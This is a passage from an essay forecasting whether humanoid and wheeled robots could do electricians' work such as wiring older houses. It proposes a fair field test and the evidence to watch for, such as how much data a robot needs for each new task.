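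A commenter on the essay who seems to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, described a 24-month plan for a robot that could leave its fenced area in industrial settings. Brooks advised against expecting it soon. Holson prefers robots with arms and a wheeled base because they don't fall over when they lose power. Wheels solve that problem in a kitchen or a warehouse, but most electricians often climb ladders.

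### Testing robots on an unfamiliar house

Wiring or repairing a house would test nearly everything the two sides disagree about, because it combines flexible cables, hidden spaces, awkward access and people nearby. A fair trial would use several occupied houses of different ages that the robot's developers had never seen. The robot would have to find a fault or add a circuit without a remote operator. A licensed electrician would inspect the work, and the full cost, including failed attempts and supervision, could not exceed an electrician's bill.

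If robots passed this test within two or three years of AI mastering remote work, leaving craft work out of a definition would have made little difference. Robots might even pass it first, because AI has not yet automated all desk work either, as its low scores on the Remote Labor Index showed. A long gap would look likely if AI had done nearly all remote work for five years, companies had spent heavily on robots, and people were still rewiring old houses by hand.

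Some evidence should arrive earlier. By November 2027 it will be clear whether language models finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks in Playground's comparison or closer to a quarter. The amount of data a robot needs for a new task is more informative than its score on an old one, since Rivière and Denain regard transfer to new settings as the main bottleneck. If the data needed per task fell from nine hours to a few minutes, a robot could learn an unfamiliar house on the job. Robots would remain too expensive for most repairs if every new house needed days of data collection, however well they performed in videos.

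Robots might also be able to wire new houses designed with machines in mind but not a house from the 1930s. Industry could then expand very quickly while electricians kept their jobs in older buildings. The trade would be largely automated if its tasks were weighted by what a robot-building economy needs, but not if they were weighted by the hours electricians work today.
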